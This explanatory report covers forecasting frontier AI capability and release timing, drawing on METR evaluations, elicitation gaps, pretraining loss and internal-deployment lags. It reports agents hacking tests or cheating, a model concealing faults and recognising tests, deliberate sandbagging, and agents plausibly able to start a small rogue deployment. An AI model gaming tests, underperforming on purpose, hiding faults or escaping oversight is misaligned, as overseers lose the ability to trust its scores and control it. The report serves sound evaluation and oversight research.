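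Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks also represent real work badly. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter pieces of work than the benchmark suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. In research summarised in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A forecaster can still use time horizons to compare a withheld model with a public one if both took the same test, but not to work out how many employees the withheld model could replace.

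### METR's assessment inside four companies

METR carried out its plan to assess whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used them and the pace of progress.

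METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when the company tried to stop it. METR considered means, motive and opportunity separately. The part on means is the most useful for estimating latent capability, because it covers what the agents could do whether or not they would try.

To assess what agents could do, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies said about their use of agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions that would take a person weeks.

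The agents did best on projects where progress is easy to check, such as those where software can test each attempt automatically. On such projects they could do work that takes human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agents had hacked the test or otherwise cheated.

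METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months. A result like this is more useful than a single score because it covers what the agents could not do and would still hold if one of the benchmarks proved faulty.

The report came out on 19 May, two months after the assessment window closed. On 8 May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart of time horizons, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It had added Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between February and April without such a warning. Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February, so METR probably saw some version of it during the window. If so, at least one of the internal models was ahead of the best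 public models at the time by a margin the time-horizon test could not measure well.

The terms of participation affect how much readers can infer from the report. Any company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its private information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that no redacted information was important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it.

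The companies had no right to approve the report itself, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is a poor guide to which company has the most advanced unreleased model.

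### When the tests run out

When a developer's tests can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, it needs other evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's May 2026 review concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

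Harder tests can help for a while. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The eight-point difference is more informative than an employee's impression, but it applies to work at one company and is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would gain.

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks into one index. METR did this in its second exercise, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because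 it included new, unreleased models. An estimate based only on public models would have been too low.

The assessment included Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. The index is biased towards tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

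Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

### How large is the elicitation gap?

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody can observe the second score directly, so evaluators estimate the gap by trying improvements to the elicitation and seeing how much they raise the score.

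Sceptics of METR's time horizons often suspect that models would perform much better in their developers' own coding products than in the scaffolds METR uses. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, while companies have put far more work into their own products. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. In a February 2026 experiment, METR compared these scaffolds with the companies' own by running Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with OpenAI's Codex.

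The specialised products, Claude Code and Codex, made no significant difference. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR then raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

One likely reason is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, even though no user was there to reply. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. The experiment shows that switching to a popular commercial scaffold adds little for these two models, but it doesn't rule out an elicitation gap.

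Other comparisons have found differences. When METR moved its tests to new software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks in the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one, perhaps because the prompts differed. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Extra computing time can also help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when working alone and 91.9 in a mode that splits the work among several subagents, according to R&D World. If the benchmark is scored out of 100, the model lost over a quarter fewer points in the second mode. Training can improve a weak ability by a larger factor. METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples, and their average success at following instructions about how to write their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on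 unfamiliar tasks.

These results do not support a standard correction, such as adding 20% to every score. Quadrupling the tokens made almost no difference in one case, while a little training tripled a score in another. The evaluator has to measure the gap between the score and what the model can do for each particular model and ability.

### Improvements that come after training

Even a thorough evaluator will miss abilities that users discover later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three main sources of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not come from pretraining or standard post-training.

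Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by combining many attempts. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, including tools, scaffolds, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Most products that companies build on a model do not extend its capabilities this way. When one does, the method can spread freely, and copying it costs far less than training a new model.

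Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics. Outsiders cannot test this gain, so its size is very hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have, so the gain could be large for the few organisations that hold such assets.

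Inference gains are the easiest to predict, because performance often rises with computing power in a regular way. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, and even the present level of asset gains is difficult to establish. One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model matters, but reply that cheaper additions let more people reach dangerous levels of ability even if the highest level stays the same.

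Because it is so hard to find the most a model can do, they recommend asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. That question is also useful for forecasting a release. Suppose Heron will probably come out in four weeks. If it can already find serious software vulnerabilities when given a simple prompt, thousands of customers could have that ability on the first day, and the developer may have to delay the release to add safeguards. If a specialist team would need six months to get the same ability out of it, the ability will probably not affect how people use Heron in its first weeks, and the developer's tests may not find it before release.

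For a forecast covering only the next few weeks, the most relevant score is therefore the one evaluators can reach with a few days or weeks of elicitation. The higher score still matters for safeguards, which must work as long as the model is available. Because elicitation often improves rapidly after a release, the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for later techniques or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. If the developer holds Heron back for six months instead of four weeks, the ability the specialist team elicited may be ready on release day, and the evaluator should test the model again.

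### Models that underperform or recognise a test

A model might also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if, for example, it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or further training. More ordinary elicitation may not help, because better tools don't change the model's goal. Developers can also sandbag by deliberately making a model look less capable than it is.

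The most direct way to look for sandbagging is to read the model's chain of thought. METR did this before GPT-5's release in August 2025, using another AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reading the chain of thought works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

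An evaluator can also train the model on tasks similar to those in the test. If the model is hiding an ability (sandbagging), a small amount of training that rewards correct answers may raise its score quickly, whereas a model that lacks the ability should improve more slowly. But the training may only have taught the model the format of the test, so a quick improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. Another check is whether the score fits the model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting text, though log-perplexity is harder to connect with any particular dangerous task.

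To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise when it is being tested and what for. In November 2026, METR published research in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This does not mean that they sandbagged, but it makes good behaviour in an alignment test weaker evidence that a model is also trying its best in a capability test.

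METR had already seen substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reasoned about the test environment. It was still somewhat reassured by the model's visible cheating and concealment, because OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, and a company that catches these faults would probably also catch worse ones. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, is more pessimistic and considers it plausible that current models could sandbag undetected in tests of covert abilities.

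### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Tests give a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that solves a hard task without cheating can do that task, but a model can also fail a task it is able to do because the evaluator used a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong scaffold, or because the model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed). *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this idea mathematically.

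They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, y. The system's true level is y₁, and evaluators want to know whether it has passed a threshold, y*. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are at each level. If the system always fails tests above its true level, the chance that evaluators notice it has passed the threshold is:

> P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y₁

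For example, a system's true level might be 10 when the threshold is 8. If the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout that range, the integral is 1 and evaluators have a 63% chance of noticing. If the sensitivity is only 0.1 because there are few good tests at that level, the chance falls to 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Bova and colleagues did not derive the sensitivities from real tests. But they show why a test with few hard tasks left can miss a dangerous system even when every remaining task works properly.

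A forecaster can use the same reasoning to work out how far to change their mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that Heron can break into a certain kind of network. Heron has a 60% chance of passing the test if it has this ability and a 2% chance if it does not. After a pass, the probability that Heron has the ability rises to about 97%. After a fail, it drops only to about 29%, which is far too high to rule the ability out.

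Better elicitation makes a failed test more informative. If it raises the chance of detecting a capability the model has from 60% to 95%, the probability that the model has the capability despite failing drops to about 5%. The main reason to report elicitation effort along with the score is that readers need it to judge how much a failure means.

Cheating weakens the evidence from a high score. If models without the ability could pass 30% of the time by exploiting the test, a pass would raise the probability that a model has the ability only from 50% to about 67%, still assuming that the test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because its highest estimate for the model depended on counting cheating as success. METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, based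 on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

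## Using pretraining loss as an early measure of capability

Evaluators can run most of the tests in the previous section only after a model has been trained further following pretraining, but they can measure log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, earlier. This is the model's average error in predicting each token of a text outside its training data, and a lower figure means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using the metric to set limits for the whole industry.

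### How to calculate the loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure the loss, engineers run a text through the model and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is:

> L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers every token. Perplexity is e^L.

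Suppose the next three tokens of a program are "return", "total" and a semicolon, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

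Engineers can measure pretraining loss before the model is a product because predicting text is what pretraining teaches it to do. They don't need a scaffold or graded tasks, and refusals can't distort the result. They can also measure each checkpoint while training continues. The loss often drops further near the end of a run, when updates to the weights get smaller, so a checkpoint from the middle may lead them to underestimate the finished model.

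Better prediction tends to go with greater ability because some tokens are hard to predict without understanding the text. Almost any model can predict a closing bracket, but to predict the expected value in a function's test, a model has to work out what the function does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge. Later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

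### The values OpenAI published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on its website. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki gave approximate log-perplexities for three models and for a range that he expects future models to reach. The other columns below follow from his figures.

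| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

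Pachocki linked each loss level to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which started producing groundbreaking results. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he warned that developers may not be testing for them yet.

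His chart of the losses also includes an internal model. According to thezvi, the loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and is lower still for the internal model. OpenAI therefore had a base model that predicted its code better than the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra. This is firmer evidence of a stronger unreleased model than the anonymous accounts Axios published two days later, although it concerns only the base model.

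Pachocki attributed the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

The chart is less useful for measuring the pace of progress, because Raschka describes its horizontal axis as "release or evaluation date". An unreleased model can only have an evaluation date. If the public models are plotted by release date, which may be months after OpenAI first measured them, the latest improvement will look faster than it was. Heron, for example, could appear in early March, when its pretraining ended, or on 22 May, when paying customers got access. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger computers.

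### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants limits because he thinks AI could soon transform pretraining research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks AI could find an "avalanche" of them as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to make the full acceleration safe.

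He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses models in the next window, on how to evaluate those models and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe. These rules would therefore apply before internal deployment, not only before release.

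The proposal leaves out most of what a developer would need to know to comply. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki did not specify the initial limit or when it might take effect. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

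Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the models, and that the limits could change as safety techniques improve. InfoCom noted that they still had not said how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have.

Such a limit would change how people forecast releases. If developers agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 and one had a model on course for 0.69, that model's expected time to deployment would depend mainly on when the industry reached the monitoring milestone. The developer would know this before pretraining ended, long before it had a product to test.

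### Similar losses, different abilities

The best reason not to treat loss as a complete measure of capability is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss on OpenAI's chart, as thezvi notes, even though they came out almost three years apart.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports how much related models improved over that period on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%. Even if project maintainers would have rejected half of GPT-5's solutions, as METR's research on that benchmark suggests they might, GPT-5 would still have solved more than ten times as many as GPT-4 Turbo. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed almost all of this progress.

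Most of the improvement came from post-training, especially training models to reason step by step. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, but the loss measures how well the base model predicts existing text without writing anything first. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

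Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of their base models, and fitted this equation:

> score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score is the model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

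If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov is not sure the result transfers, particularly to a world with a cap. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more money and staff into everything else, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up.

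The link between particular losses and particular abilities is also uncertain. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster who learns that a new model has reached a loss of 0.69 can reasonably expect it to be stronger, but cannot infer that it can design a drug or break into a bank.

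Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, as PYMNTS reports. A simple example shows how a model can have a lower loss and still be wrong more often. Suppose a text has 99 easy tokens and one that gives the answer to a problem:

| | Probability of each easy token | Probability of the correct answer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 0.109 |
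| Model B | 95% | 10% | 0.074 |

Model B has the lower loss because it is slightly more confident on 99 tokens, but Model A is six times as likely to give the right answer. Developers would rarely see a case this extreme, because models that predict easy tokens better usually predict hard ones better too. But they can't tell from the average loss which tokens improved.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, similarly objects that loss cannot show what an agent will do with a key that gives it access to other software. He would base limits on tests in isolated environments, such as whether an agent completes its tasks and stays within its permissions. These tests are closer to the risks people care about, but they have the problems described in the previous section. Pachocki agrees that perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, but values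 it because it may still be informative when today's benchmarks are not.

Another weakness he lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. As models approach this minimum, their losses will fall more slowly, but each small reduction may bring a larger gain in ability.

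A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the error that a better model could still eliminate if the lowest achievable loss is 0.50, and 64% if it is 0.65. A forecaster who sees the loss flatten therefore cannot tell whether progress has slowed or the models are close to that limit.

### Tokens, bytes and training data

The losses of different companies' models are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, so that each has a total loss of 1,000. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity (average loss per token) is 1.00. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 800 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.25. The second model looks worse, although it predicts the passage equally well.

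This may affect OpenAI's own chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart might not correct for the change. If o200k splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a later model with a reported loss of 0.91 would have scored about 0.86 with the old tokenizer. Pretraining would then have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart's apparent standstill suggests.

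Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes (units of computer storage) instead of tokens removes this distortion, because the passage has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a company uses. If the passage above is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.25 per byte. Engineers often convert this figure to bits by dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693), which gives 0.36 bits per byte.

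Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested in a statement quoted by thezvi that developers might need to report bits per byte in future. Microsoft did not need to for MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. The result was 0.819, which Suleyman put "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called OpenAI's permission a special case and thought industry-wide comparisons would need other test texts.

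Loss per byte only partly solves the problem, because a model also has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. A model trained mostly on code will usually have a lower loss on code than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his series because, given what OpenAI trained them on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

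Accidental overlap between the training data and the test text can exaggerate a model's improvement even more. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 on a test text, and its successor is no better in general but saw copies of a tenth of the text in training. If the loss on that tenth falls to 0.10, the average falls to 0.82. That drop of 0.08 is as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Testing on private company code reduces the risk of this overlap but prevents outsiders from verifying the figures.

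Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. One criticism is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

Ivanov's results offer some reassurance. He calculated losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main estimate hardly changed when he switched between them. But he tested open-weight models on public kinds of text, so OpenAI's newest models might still have a special advantage on OpenAI's code. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

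A cap would also give developers a reason to make their scores worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity on text with a Z is infinite however capable it is. An inspector would spot this trick, but there may be subtler ones.

### What the loss adds to a forecast

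Pretraining loss is most reliable for comparing models from the same developer, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Suppose that on 2 March, the day after Heron's pretraining ends, the developer measures Heron's loss at 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the base model of its current public product. The developer then has good evidence that Heron is the stronger base model, 63 days before the first partner companies get access and 121 days before Heron reaches the consumer app.

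Evaluators could use those weeks to prepare harder tests. The loss would also help them interpret the results. If Heron did no better than the current product on programming tasks despite its lower loss, they should suspect poor elicitation or sandbagging before concluding that the new model is no more capable.

Outsiders can use pretraining loss this way for very few companies. When Hindustan Times covered the disclosure, no comparable figures from other developers were available, and Microsoft's later figure covers a single model. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, but thought securities law might make this difficult for Anthropic until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. Even if outsiders could not compare the figures between companies, they would still show whether each company's newest base model is much better than its last.

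Pretraining loss does not give a release date, because it contains no information about how long further training and safety tests will take or whether the developer has enough chips to serve customers. Heron's loss would be 0.74 whether the developer planned to sell it in May or never. A developer can also release better products after its loss stops falling, as OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, when its products improved greatly while its base models' losses barely changed.

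## Learning from past gaps between internal use and release

To estimate a release date, most forecasters start with how long earlier models took to go from internal use to release. The dates when internal use began are the hardest to establish, and forecasters have to piece them together from leaks, company statements and system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests and safeguards.

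### Observed lags since GPT-4

GPT-4 is the usual historical example. OpenAI had a working version by August 2022, when it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, and released it on 14 March 2023. Pistillo (2026) writes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before release.

The August date comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked against system cards and evaluators' reports. The list, which also covers newer models, gives the dates when outside testers first received a version of a model. The model must have existed by then, but staff may have been using it for much longer. For example, testers first received Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before its release, but Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of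 giving staff several snapshots of that model during late-stage training.

Three models from 2026 have better start dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February, and selected partners got the model on 7 April. In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and that Altman had told employees to expect a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

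*GPT 6*, a page on a model-tracking site, puts the end of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining at about July 2026, without confirmation from OpenAI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get Astra first, on 3 September, followed by paying customers "in the coming days".

| Model | Start event | End event | Lag | Source for the start |
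|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI recruits outside testers, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR gets a checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | British government testers get access, 22 September 2025 | Release, 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | British government testers start work, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | miclchen |
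| Claude Opus 4.6 | The evaluator Apollo Research gets a checkpoint, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining has ended by 24 March 2026 | Paid subscribers, 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pretraining ends, about July 2026 | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | About 5 to 9 weeks | *GPT 6* |
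| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ends, July 2026 | No release planned | At least 4 months by December 2026 | The Indian Express |

Much of the drop in the lag column, from half a year to a week or two, comes from measuring from different start events. The seven-day lag for Sonnet 4.5 runs from one tester's first access to release, and the model certainly existed before that tester had access.

The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI took more than six months to release GPT-4 after it had a version worth testing. If the reported dates are right, it released Astra within about nine weeks of the end of pretraining. GPT-5.5 may have been released just as quickly, though pretraining could have ended some time before Altman's memo. A forecaster who applied GPT-4's lag to Spud in March would have expected a release in the autumn. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks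 AI progress, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

The time between two releases can be shorter than the time it takes to prepare either model, because a company can work on several models at once. Similarly, a car factory that finishes a car every minute takes much longer than a minute to build each one. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, but preparing GPT-5.5 may have taken longer than that.

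As with Mythos Preview, Astra's internal use has no single start date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use before more staff could run it as a coding agent. If a developer adds such a stage but counts only from wide internal use, its lag between internal use and release may appear to shorten.

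### A vague remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Executives sometimes mention a model's age in passing, and forecasters who have little else to go on turn the remark into data. In late January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training "was conducted 9-12 months ago". Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an upgrade in October 2024, about seven and three months before the essay. Subtracting those figures gives four possible lags:

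| Version he meant | Training 9 months before the essay | Training 12 months before the essay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| October 2024 | 6 months | 9 months |

A lag of two months would suggest that Anthropic released models almost as soon as they were ready, and a lag of nine months would suggest a large private lead. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which points to the June 2024 release and narrows the lag to between two and five months.

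That is still a guess, because he was comparing Anthropic's costs with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and had no reason to be precise about versions. "Training" could also mean pretraining alone or everything up to the finished product. A forecaster can record the remark as "two to five months, possibly up to nine", but should not treat the midpoint as a measurement.

### Matching capabilities instead of names

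A second method tracks a level of ability rather than a single model. The forecaster picks the level, finds when an internal model and a public model each first reached it, and counts the time between. The public model can have a different name or come from a different company. This method suits a government that wants to know when an ability will spread.

Epoch AI has used the method to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three of its scores are enough to show the arithmetic:

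| Model | Weights | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

On 20 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 and lower than Gemini 3 Pro. If these were the only models, the last day on which no closed model beat Kimi's score would be 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The gap on 20 April would therefore be 154 days, or about five months. The gap then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

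Epoch made this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark data. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The average gap was four months. Under a stricter rule, where the open model's score must be higher outright, the average was six months.

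The answer also depends on which model's level the forecaster starts from. The wait for an open model as good as GPT-5 lasted 256 days, from 7 August to 20 April. Another open model, GLM-5.1, scored 149.94 on 7 April, only 0.06 points short, and counting it as a match would shorten the wait by 13 days.

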